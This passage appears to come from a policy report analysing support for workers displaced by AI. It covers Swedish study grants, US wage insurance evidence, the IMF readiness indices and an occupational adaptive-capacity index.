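The grant replaces 80% of pay up to a ceiling. *Uppdrag att effektivisera processen om fastställande av årlig inkomst gällande omställningsstudiestöd* (2026), a report by the Swedish student aid agency (CSN) and social insurance agency (Försäkringskassan), gives the 2026 maximum as about 25,000 kronor a month before tax. Workers reach that maximum at a monthly wage of 31,275 kronor, so someone who earns 40,000 kronor gets back about 63% of their pay. They can also borrow roughly 9,400 kronor a month.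 Collective agreements add more for many private-sector employees. At the 2024 thresholds, the agreements would raise this worker's grant to about 31,000 kronor.

The support covers at most 44 weeks of full-time study. People under 40 can use it only for courses of up to 80 weeks. Older people can use it towards a longer course, such as a three-year degree, but must pay for the rest another way. By contrast, injured Danish workers could draw an income at the level of disability benefit while they took a degree.

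### Who has used the study support

The number of recipients grew from 5,200 in 2023 to 12,400 in 2024 and 20,900 in 2025. Even so, CSN's *Studiestödet 2025* shows that the agency paid out only about 2 billion kronor in grants in 2025, less than half of the 4.4 billion the government had set aside. Many early applicants did not qualify or gave up waiting. Of the 61,700 people who had received a decision by the end of 2024, only 23% were approved.

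Many decisions came too late to be useful. Among applicants for courses starting in autumn 2024, 18% had an answer before the course began. The share rose to 25% for spring 2025 and 63% for autumn 2025, then fell to 48% for spring 2026. One reason is that the student aid agency has to ask the social insurance agency to work out each applicant's income, and the requests pile up every April and October. The two agencies found no cheap way to speed this up, so the student aid agency is drafting rules that would let it calculate income itself.

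Delays in awarding grants probably discourage the people who have most to lose. A 45-year-old with a mortgage can hardly resign in August without knowing whether a grant will come in November. CSN's *Erfarenheter av omställningsstudiestöd* (2025) examined refusals from the second round of applications. Applicants aged 40 and over were more than twice as likely as younger ones to have been refused because they had never registered for the course.

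Fredriksson and Seim (2024), in *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet*, linked the first two rounds of applications to population records. People in the occupations most at risk from AI were much less likely to apply than those in the safest occupations. Among people with the same occupation and level of education, those at higher risk of unemployment applied more often, but the agency approved them less often. When their risk of unemployment was 5 points higher, their chance of approval was 12 points lower. By 2025, 86% of recipients were studying beyond high school level, so the support has mostly gone to people who were already fairly well placed to study.

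Successful and unsuccessful applicants were about equally likely to have any earnings from work after the courses began. Fredriksson and Seim conclude that the support mainly paid for studies people would have done anyway. That may be too harsh on the scheme as it works now. Many applicants in those rounds had to decide whether to study before they knew if they would get the money, so the grant could hardly have influenced that decision.

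The recipients' answers are only a little more encouraging. In a survey of people who received support in 2023, 33% told CSN they would not, or probably would not, have studied without it. About half said they would have applied for ordinary student aid instead, which costs the state much less. Just over half of those who had clearly finished their studies had changed industry. It is too early to judge the effect on earnings, but much of the money seems to pay for further training within a career rather than retraining for a new one.

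### Wage insurance

Study support helps people who can afford to spend months out of work, while wage insurance helps those who take a job quickly. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid $50,000 or less. It covered half the difference between their old and new pay for two years, up to $10,000. The option began as a pilot in 2002 and became easier to use in 2009, when Congress dropped the 26-week deadline for finding a job.

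Suppose the scheme had covered the claims clerk who used to earn $50,000.

| New job | New pay | Subsidy in first year | Total income in first year | Total subsidy over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk at a rival insurer | $46,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 | $4,000 |
| Payroll clerk at a hospital | $38,000 | $6,000 | $44,000 | $10,000 |
| Warehouse worker | $32,000 | $9,000 | $41,000 | $10,000 |

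Without the limit, the payroll clerk would have received $12,000 and the warehouse worker $18,000. The subsidy makes taking a lower-paid job more attractive than waiting, but it could encourage people to settle for worse jobs than they might otherwise have found. Anyone still looking for work when unemployment insurance runs out loses part of the subsidy, because the two years start then.

### What the age limit reveals

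People aged 49 and 50 who lose jobs at the same plant should have similar prospects, but only the 50-year-old could claim wage insurance straight away. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used this difference to study 76,500 people who lost their jobs between 2009 and 2013. In simplified notation, they estimated

y_i = β₀ + β₁D_i + β₂(a_i − 50) + β₃D_i(a_i − 50) + ε_i

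where y_i is worker i's employment or earnings, a_i is the worker's age at the time of the job loss, and D_i is 1 for those aged 50 or over. The terms with β₂ and β₃ allow for the gradual effect of age on each side of the limit, so β₁ measures the sudden jump at 50. People just under 50 could become eligible while they were still searching, so the study left out those who turned 50 soon after losing their job.

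Americans can also get disability benefits more easily from age 50, which leads some to stop working. To remove that effect, the researchers measured the same jump among workers whose petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance the government had rejected. Those workers faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance. The table shows the results two years after the job loss, in percentage points.

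| Jump at age 50 | Approved workers | Rejected workers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in work | +8.8 | −7.7 | +16.5 |
| Earnings as a share of former earnings | +7.0 | −7.1 | +14.1 |

About half of the estimated effect therefore comes from the drop among rejected workers, and the estimate would be too large if disability benefits affected approved workers less than rejected workers. Evidence from age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change, suggests that the two groups respond similarly. Approved workers' employment and earnings fell at 55 by about as much as rejected workers' did at 50.

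Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 (about 27%) more in total than similar workers just under the age limit, not counting the subsidy. They went back to work about three months sooner, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the gain. Their new jobs did not pay less, perhaps because employers make worse offers to people who have been unemployed for longer. By the fourth year, eligible workers were no longer clearly more likely to have a job.

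The scheme seems to have brought the government more money than it cost. Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government gained about $10,800 per eligible worker from extra tax and lower spending on unemployment benefits, while subsidies and administration probably cost about $3,100. Slightly more than half of the gain came from unemployment benefits, which these workers could draw for much longer than most Americans. A scheme for people with only 26 weeks of benefits might therefore save less.

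The main estimates cover only firms where the researchers expected many workers to use the scheme. When they selected firms differently, the estimated four-year gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000. The scheme was also small, with just over 30,000 recipients between 2009 and 2021. If millions could claim, employers might offer lower wages, and subsidised workers might take jobs that would have gone to others.

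Results elsewhere were weaker, possibly because the rules were stricter. A Canadian trial had only modest effects. It paid 75% of the difference between workers' old and new wages but required them to find full-time work within 26 weeks. In Germany, older workers had to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

### Wage insurance or retraining

Workers above and below the American age limit for wage insurance could also use TAA's training and extended benefits. The study therefore measures what wage insurance adds to that package rather than its effect compared with no help at all. Some of the early gain may reflect the lock-in effect, because younger workers were on courses while older ones were already earning.

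*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) compares wage insurance with retraining more directly, using records of 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia. Of those aged 50 to 54, 30% received wage insurance, compared with 5% of those aged 45 to 49, most of whom trained instead. The older group was more likely to have a job in the first three years. After that, its employment was similar or slightly lower and its earnings were a little lower. This suggests that the two kinds of help have similar long-term results, but the comparison probably understates the benefit of wage insurance, because displaced workers' earnings and employment tend to decline with age.

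Wage insurance and retraining mostly suit different people. A 58-year-old clerk who can start in payroll next month has little time to recover the cost of a long course, and wage insurance would make up part of the lost pay. A 35-year-old with the same option would earn $38,000 once the insurance payments ended and would still have 30 years to work, so a course that led to a better-paid occupation could be worth much more.

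The American wage insurance scheme did not make workers any more likely to change industry, although supporters had hoped it would serve as retraining on the job by helping people start again in growing industries. Eligibility also made no measurable difference to the share of workers still without a job after four years, which was about a fifth among those just under the qualifying age. Later American rules combined wage insurance with retraining by letting people claim the subsidy for a job of at least 20 hours a week if they were also on an approved course.

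### Why one part is hard to copy alone

A country that copies only Denmark's dismissal rules ends up closer to the United States, where employers can dismiss workers easily but a low-paid worker has almost no income support by the third year of unemployment. Copying only the benefits risks repeating Denmark's experience before 1994. Compulsory programmes are the hardest part to set up, because they need many caseworkers who know each person's situation in detail and have the authority to make decisions. Kreiner and Svarer calculate that matching Danish spending on active measures would cost the United States about $440 billion a year. They add that Danes trust their government more and are more likely to see unemployed people as unlucky than as lazy, which makes the taxes easier to defend.

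Swedish councils depend on organisations that can commit whole industries to paying for them. Collective agreements cover 84% of workers in Denmark, which has a similar bargaining tradition, but only 12% in the United States. The United States could set up public councils, but it would have to fund them another way, and it has no union federation that could accept looser dismissal rules in return for study support on behalf of most workers.

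Wage insurance is easier to copy, since an agency needs little more than records of workers' old and new pay. But it depends on workers having jobs to accept, and much of its saving comes from unemployment benefits that would otherwise have continued.

Employers can use looser dismissal rules as soon as they take effect, but new support for workers takes years to run smoothly. Two years after the Swedish reform, more than 80% of applicants for study support were still waiting for an answer when their course began.

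## Indices of how ready countries and workers are

A composite index combines several indicators into a single score by rescaling and averaging them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes two that deal with AI and work. Its AI Preparedness Index scores whole economies, and its Skill Readiness Index compares countries' capacity to train workers in new skills. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre have built another, which estimates how well workers in each American occupation could cope with losing their jobs. Single scores are easy to compare, but they depend on which indicators their makers chose and how they weighted them.

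### How the AI Preparedness Index works

In June 2024, the IMF opened a public dashboard for the index that covers 174 economies. Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, describes it as a way for policymakers to work out what they must do for everyone to benefit from AI. The scores are for 2023 and average four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics.

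The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a technical note, gives one formula for putting phone lines, tariffs and survey answers on the same scale:

s = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x is a country's value on an indicator, and x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest values among all the countries. The worst country therefore scores 0 and the best scores 1.

In an imaginary country, business executives rate retraining policies at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the lowest rating of any country is 2 and the highest is 6, this country scores (4.5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.625. The IMF averages this score with those of the other ten indicators in the labour dimension, then averages the four dimensions. If the labour dimension comes to 0.60 and the others to 0.70, 0.50 and 0.80, the overall score is 0.65. If the government then improves retraining enough for executives to rate it 5.5, the indicator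 rises to 0.875, the labour dimension to about 0.623 and the overall score to about 0.656.

A country that went from the worst retraining in the world to the best would gain only 1/44 of the total index, or about 0.023, because retraining counts for 1/11 of a dimension that makes up a quarter of the index. The table shows how much one indicator counts in each dimension, assuming a country has data for every indicator and each entry in the IMF's list counts once.

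| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each in the total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | 0.025 | Fixed telephone lines per 100 people |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | 0.023 | Retraining and other active policies |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | 0.042 | Average tariff |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | 0.125 | How well the law adapts to digital business |

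In the IMF's index, each dimension makes up a quarter of the total, however many indicators it contains. As a result, retraining counts for slightly less than fixed telephone lines, and the five labour market indicators together count for less (5/44, or 0.114) than executives' opinion of how well the law adapts to digital business.

As a check, the IMF also combined the indicators using principal component analysis, which sets weights according to how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. The overall scores therefore don't depend much on the method of averaging. But this doesn't justify giving retraining so small a weight, because indicators that tend to rise together produce similar totals under many different weights.

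A country's score can also change when nothing in the country has changed. If executives in the best-rated country raised their rating from 6 to 7, the imaginary country's score for its 4.5 rating would fall from 0.625 to 0.5. Missing data is another problem. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Taiwan and Somalia, because they had figures for fewer than a quarter of the indicators in at least one dimension. Figures for three of the 11 labour indicators are still enough for a score.

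### What the labour market indicators measure

Six of the 11 indicators in the labour dimension cover education and digital skills. The other five describe the labour market.

| Indicator | Based on | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wage setting | Executives' opinions | Individual companies set pay, without central bargaining |
| Pay and productivity | Executives' opinions | The market determines pay |
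| Internal mobility | Executives' opinions | Workers can easily move between regions |
| Active labour market policies | Executives' opinions | Public policies help unemployed people retrain and find work |
| Social protection | International Labour Organization data | Schemes cover more of the population |

The opinions come from a yearly survey by the World Economic Forum. According to *Pillar 8*, a set of notes on the Forum's labour market data for 2017 and 2018, the survey asked to what extent active policies "help unemployed people to reskill and find new employment", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a great extent). The IMF's note links to data for this question from 2017 to 2019, so the opinions in an index of AI preparedness for 2023 seem to be from before the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT.

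In 2019, the World Economic Forum kept 12,987 survey responses from business executives in 139 economies, an average of 93 per economy, according to its *Global Competitiveness Report 2019*. The survey therefore did not cover at least 35 of the 174 economies in the IMF's index.

The Forum defends surveying business leaders on the grounds that comparable statistics are often missing and that these leaders are arguably well placed to judge the conditions they work in. Executives may also know things that budgets don't show, such as that an expensive training programme produces nobody they want to hire. But they see retraining from an employer's point of view and may know little about workers who never reach an interview.

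*Is the Global Competitiveness Index a Reliable Tool* (2021), a study of how Peru uses the Forum's data, points out that the country's labour market scores rest largely on the opinions of 98 executives, mainly from firms with 100 or more workers. If the 98 were a random sample and their answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their average would probably be within 0.3 points of the average for all Peruvian executives. An error of that size would hardly affect a total in which the question counts for 1/44, but it would be enough to reverse the order of two countries with similar retraining scores. A larger survey would reduce this error, but it would not correct the bias from asking mostly large employers.

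The question on mobility has a similar weakness. An executive in a capital city may consider workers mobile because graduates move there easily. As the American evidence on robots showed, a region's migration figures can change because fewer people move in, while displaced workers stay where they are. To test executives' answers, researchers would have to compare them with the number of displaced workers who moved and found a job.

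It is also debatable whether company-level wage setting makes a country better prepared. The IMF argues that flexible pay encourages firms to adopt AI, but accepts that centralised bargaining can protect workers' rights and promote retraining by their current employers. Sweden's job security councils, which help displaced workers, depend on collective agreements. A country may therefore score lower on the index because of the bargaining system that funds such help.

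The social protection indicator measures how many people are covered, but not how much they receive or for how long. The AI preparedness index also omits dismissal rules, so a government could double notice periods or abolish severance pay without directly changing its score. Data on these rules were available, and the World Economic Forum's 2018 index included redundancy costs and hiring and firing practices alongside active labour market policies and internal mobility.

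### Readiness to adopt AI or to protect workers

According to the IMF's note, the index measures preparedness to adopt AI. Retraining and social protection are included as ways to limit the harm, and together they make up 2/44 of the total, or 0.045. A country with the worst retraining and social protection in the world could therefore score as high as 0.955 if it led on everything else, even though workers displaced by AI there would get very little help.

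Countries with high scores may even face more disruption. Melina reports IMF estimates that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies, 24% in emerging economies and 18% in low-income countries. Advanced economies also tend to be better prepared to adopt AI.

Much of the score reflects how rich and well educated a country has long been. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank study, tested 67 historical, political and economic characteristics to see which best predicted a country's preparedness. Countries with higher life expectancy, more higher education and larger economies in 1960 tend to score better today, as do countries in East Asia. Those with a history of revolutions and coups tend to score worse.

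Mandon compared each country's score with the score predicted by the complexity of its exports and research. Countries counted as overperformers if they beat this prediction and also scored above the average and median for their income group. They include Singapore and Denmark, but also Rwanda, Ghana and Viet Nam. This comparison is fairer to poorer countries than a simple ranking. But retraining counts for so little in the index that a country can overperform without doing anything for displaced workers.

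For the same reason, comparing total scores with spending on training would reveal little. If countries that spend more also scored higher, the most likely explanation would be that rich countries do both. The retraining indicator itself would be worth comparing with spending and with the number of displaced workers who complete a course.

The IMF recommends using the index to find areas that need improvement, but advises against using it to rank countries because so many of its indicators are based on opinions. A government that wants to know how well it helps displaced workers should therefore look at the individual indicators and ignore the total.

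### The Skill Readiness Index

The IMF's newer index leaves out infrastructure and regulation. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, define new skills as ones that were rare or did not exist a decade ago, such as using cloud computing platforms. The index estimates how well a country can supply them. It averages four components:

- young people graduating with new IT skills
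- young people graduating with other new skills
- the share of adults who took part in job-related learning
- adults' average scores in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving

Instead of comparing each country with the best and worst, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations it is above or below the average, called z, and rescaled it as

s = (z + 3) / 6

If 50% of adults in a country took part in job-related learning, and the average across all countries is 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, then z is 1 and the country scores 4/6, or 0.67, on this component. An average country scores 0.5. With four equally weighted components, this difference adds about 0.04 to the country's total. One extreme country distorts the other scores less under this method than under the AI Preparedness Index formula.

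The study's main text describes an index of 24 countries with three equally weighted components, but its annex and chart have 23 countries and four components. With three components, graduates and job-related learning each make up a third of the index; with four, graduates make up half and job-related learning a quarter.

The IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026) ranks Ireland, Finland and Denmark highest and Hungary, Italy and Chile lowest. Jaumotte and colleagues attribute the leaders' success to their many graduates in relevant fields, good adult skills and strong retraining systems.

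Jaumotte and colleagues estimated the graduate figures indirectly. They used online profiles of American workers to estimate the share of graduates in each field of study who have new skills, then assumed the same share in every other country. An Irish computing graduate therefore counts the same as an American one, even if their courses taught different skills. Ireland's lead partly reflects how many people graduate in technical fields there, including any who later emigrate.

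Figures on new graduates are also a poor guide to a 50-year-old clerk's chances of retraining. The learning component is more relevant, but it has the same weaknesses as other participation figures. A country could score well on the whole index while offering almost nothing to people who are out of work.

### Comparing the ranking with other evidence

The Skill Readiness Index and the AI Preparedness Index have a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This moderately close match is weak evidence that either index is accurate, because both include measures of education and technical graduates.

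Austria spent a far larger share of its GDP than the United States on training unemployed people in 2016, yet the United States is 9th in the skill ranking and Austria 19th. Both measures can be right, because the index mostly covers people who are not unemployed.

The index does not cover dismissal rules or migration, so countries with similar scores can differ in how much they protect workers. The Netherlands, for example, ranks 8th, directly above the United States, but has much stricter dismissal rules.

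Checking whether displaced workers recover better in countries that score well is a harder test. The table compares the ranking with Bertheau and colleagues' estimates of these workers' earnings losses in seven European countries.

| Country | Skill Readiness rank out of 23 | Earnings loss five years after displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3 | 12% |
| Sweden | 11 | 11% |
| France | 13 | 12% |
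| Spain | 16 | 33% |
| Austria | 19 | 22% |
| Portugal | 20 | 24% |
| Italy | 22 | 28% |

The three countries with the smallest job losses also rank highest on the index, which is mildly encouraging. But Spain had the largest loss and still ranks above Austria, Portugal and Italy. Seven countries are too few to rule out coincidence, and most of the losses happened before the years the index describes, so the comparison cannot show whether the index predicts job losses.

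A fair test of an index would be to calculate it from data collected before a past shock, such as the 2008 financial crisis, and then check whether displaced workers recovered faster in countries with higher scores. The test would also have to account for national income and the depth of each country's recession. The Forum has surveyed executives for about 40 years, so its older survey responses may provide some of the data.

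Jaumotte and colleagues' own results suggest that new skills may not protect workers. They studied American regions where employers had begun to ask for AI skills. Five years later, in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and gain little from working alongside it, employment was 3.6% lower in regions with more demand for AI skills than in other regions. This does not prove that the new skills caused the difference, but firms in a country that is good at supplying AI specialists may also adopt AI faster and employ fewer clerks.

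### Scoring the adaptive capacity of occupations

Manning and Aguirre's index measures protection by what workers themselves have to fall back on, and leaves out most of what governments do for them. They use the term "adaptive capacity" for workers' ability to get through a job loss and into new work with the least harm to their welfare. They score 356 occupations on four components.

| Component | How it is measured | Effect on the score |
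|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles and after subtracting unsecured debt | Raises it |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to other occupations, especially large and growing ones | Raises it |
| Local density | Workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work | Raises it |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Lowers it |

The second component builds on task distance. In simplified notation, the transferability of occupation i is

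T_i = Σ_j E_j (1 + g_j) S_ij / Σ_j E_j (1 + g_j)

S_ij is the similarity between occupations i and j, E_j is the number of people who work in occupation j, and g_j is its expected growth from 2024 to 2034. Suppose a claims clerk could become a payroll clerk (similarity 0.95) or a nursing assistant (0.58). There are 100,000 payroll jobs, a number officials expect to fall by 10%, and 200,000 nursing assistant jobs, a number they expect to grow by 10%. The clerk's transferability is then 0.69, compared with 0.70 without the growth adjustment.

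The correction for growth is small because an occupation that will shrink by a tenth still counts for nine tenths of its present size. If AI removes payroll jobs faster than the official forecast, similarity to payroll work will be much less useful than the score implies. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their index is probably most informative when a worker loses a job while related occupations remain stable, and less so if AI affects a whole group of similar occupations at once.

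Manning and Aguirre first limit extreme values in the four components, then express each component in standard deviations from the mean and reverse the sign for age. They average the four with equal weights and convert the result into a percentile. A score of 0.75 means that the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75% of American workers.

#### Whether the components predict recovery

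Manning and Aguirre chose the components based on earlier research, which is stronger for some than for others. The evidence on age is good. Henry Farber found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. Christina Gathmann and others studied mass layoffs and found that workers aged 51 to 65 still had lower employment four years later, while those under 50 had lost almost nothing.

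Some evidence also supports using population density and transferable skills as indicators. Susan Athey and others found that population density was one of the best predictors of displaced Swedish workers' earnings losses. In another study, a 10-point increase in the transferability of skills was associated with earnings losses only 1% to 4% smaller.

Savings help people pay their bills and search for longer, but they don't reliably lead to better-paid work. David Card and others found that severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches without meaningfully raising wages. Longer unemployment benefits raised later wages slightly in Austria and lowered them in Germany. Savings therefore belong in an index of the hardship a job loss causes, but they are a weaker guide to pay in the next job.

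The combined score also needs its own evidence, beyond the evidence for each component. The main text of Manning and Aguirre's paper does not test whether displaced workers from high-scoring occupations recovered better than those from low-scoring ones. Manning and Aguirre weighted the components equally for simplicity and note that some may matter more than others. Evidence on education, which is not in the index, shows how hard it can be to choose weights. One study they cite found wage losses of 20% for displaced workers with a bachelor's degree and 3% for high school dropouts, while the Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

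An occupation's average can also differ greatly from an individual's situation. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects, whose occupation has a high score. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked in several industries. The other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market.

### Why 6.1 million became 3.3 million

The index is best known for its count of workers who are in both the most exposed quarter of the workforce and the quarter with the least adaptive capacity. The working paper counts 6.1 million. About 86% of them are women, according to Manning and colleagues, and these workers' share of local employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. But the abstract of the Manning and Aguirre chapter in a 2026 book reports only 3.3 million.

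| | Working paper | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 356 | 300 |
| Share of US workforce covered | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Highly exposed workers | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
| With above-median adaptive capacity | 26.5 million | 23.9 million |
| With low adaptive capacity | 6.1 million | 3.3 million |
| The rest, by subtraction | 4.5 million | 7.5 million |

The chapter covers fewer occupations, but its abstract does not explain why, or why the count fell by nearly half. The last three rows suggest a partial explanation for the fall. Both versions place between 10.6 and 10.8 million highly exposed workers at or below the median, but the chapter counts about 3 million fewer of them as "low" and about 3 million more between that cutoff and the median.

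A few large occupations close to the cutoff could change the count substantially. The working paper sets the cutoff at the 25th percentile. General office clerks are at 22, medical secretaries at 23 and insurance sales agents at 24, and together they number 3.8 million. If small changes in the data or method lifted all three above 25, the count would fall from 6.1 million to 2.3 million. Claims clerks, at 30, are already outside the group, although few people would say they are much better placed than office clerks.

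The working paper includes any occupation with at least 15 respondents in the survey that supplies the savings data, so a few people can shift an occupation's median and slightly change its score. Manning and colleagues warn that results for single occupations are sensitive to the method, while the general pattern is more stable. Both versions find that highly exposed workers tend to have more adaptive capacity than others, and that the vulnerable minority are mostly in clerical and administrative work.

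The count also depends on dividing workers into quarters. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, about 6% of workers would be in both the highest quarter for exposure and the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity by chance. The actual share is 4.2% in the working paper and 2.5% in the chapter. Because the index ranks workers against each other, a quarter of them would still be in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity if every American's savings doubled. The index can show who is worse placed than others, but not how many people would be unable to cope.

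Either count may be enough for a government deciding whom to help first, since clerical staff come out as vulnerable in both. But the counts differ too much to set a budget. A $5,000 course for everyone in the group would cost $30.5 billion if the group has 6.1 million people and $16.5 billion if it has 3.3 million.

### What better data would record

Researchers could test the occupational index with existing records. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a study of whether AI adoption could outpace workers' ability to adjust, cites the US government's survey of displaced workers and its records of WIOA participants, both of which are public. Researchers could give each displaced worker the score of their former occupation and check whether people from low-scoring occupations took longer to find work or lost more pay. However, the survey is too small to support many conclusions about rare occupations,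 and many WIOA records lack occupation codes.

*Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, from GovAI, the research centre where Manning works, recommends collecting frequent data on where firms use AI, tracking job transitions better and studying vulnerable groups in more detail. Earlier research on displaced workers suggests what to record about each transition.

| What to record | Why it matters |
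|---|---|
| Occupation before and after the job loss | Shows whether people leave exposed work or return to it |
| Whether the employer had automated the tasks | Separates AI from mergers, closures and other causes |
| Pay and employment for at least five years, including people without work | Short follow-ups can miss both later gains and gains that fade |
| Notice, severance pay and benefits | Shows how much protection workers received in practice |
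| Subject and length of any course | Separates retraining from a one-day class |
| Region of residence before and after | Distinguishes displaced workers who move from changes in who arrives |
| Age, savings and household circumstances | Shows who is vulnerable within an occupation |

The same records would have to cover similar workers who kept their jobs, so that researchers could estimate how displaced workers would have fared without the job loss. Linked employer-employee data in several countries already include pay, employment and often region. It is harder to find out why a job was lost, since an employer may not know whether AI or weak sales made it unnecessary. With data on when each firm adopted AI, researchers could compare firms before and after adoption, as the Dutch study of automation did, without relying on the employer's account.

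With enough individual records, researchers would no longer have to weight the components of an index equally. Manning and Aguirre suggest estimating the weights from how much displaced workers with different characteristics lose, as Athey and others did in Sweden. These weights would come from past job losses, so researchers would have to update them if AI changed which skills employers want.

Opinion surveys could remain useful if they included displaced workers. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of exposure measures, describes a study in which 1,500 workers helped assess 844 tasks, including by saying which ones they wanted AI to take over. A similar survey of displaced workers could cover whether anyone offered them a course, whether they could afford to take it and whether it led to a job.
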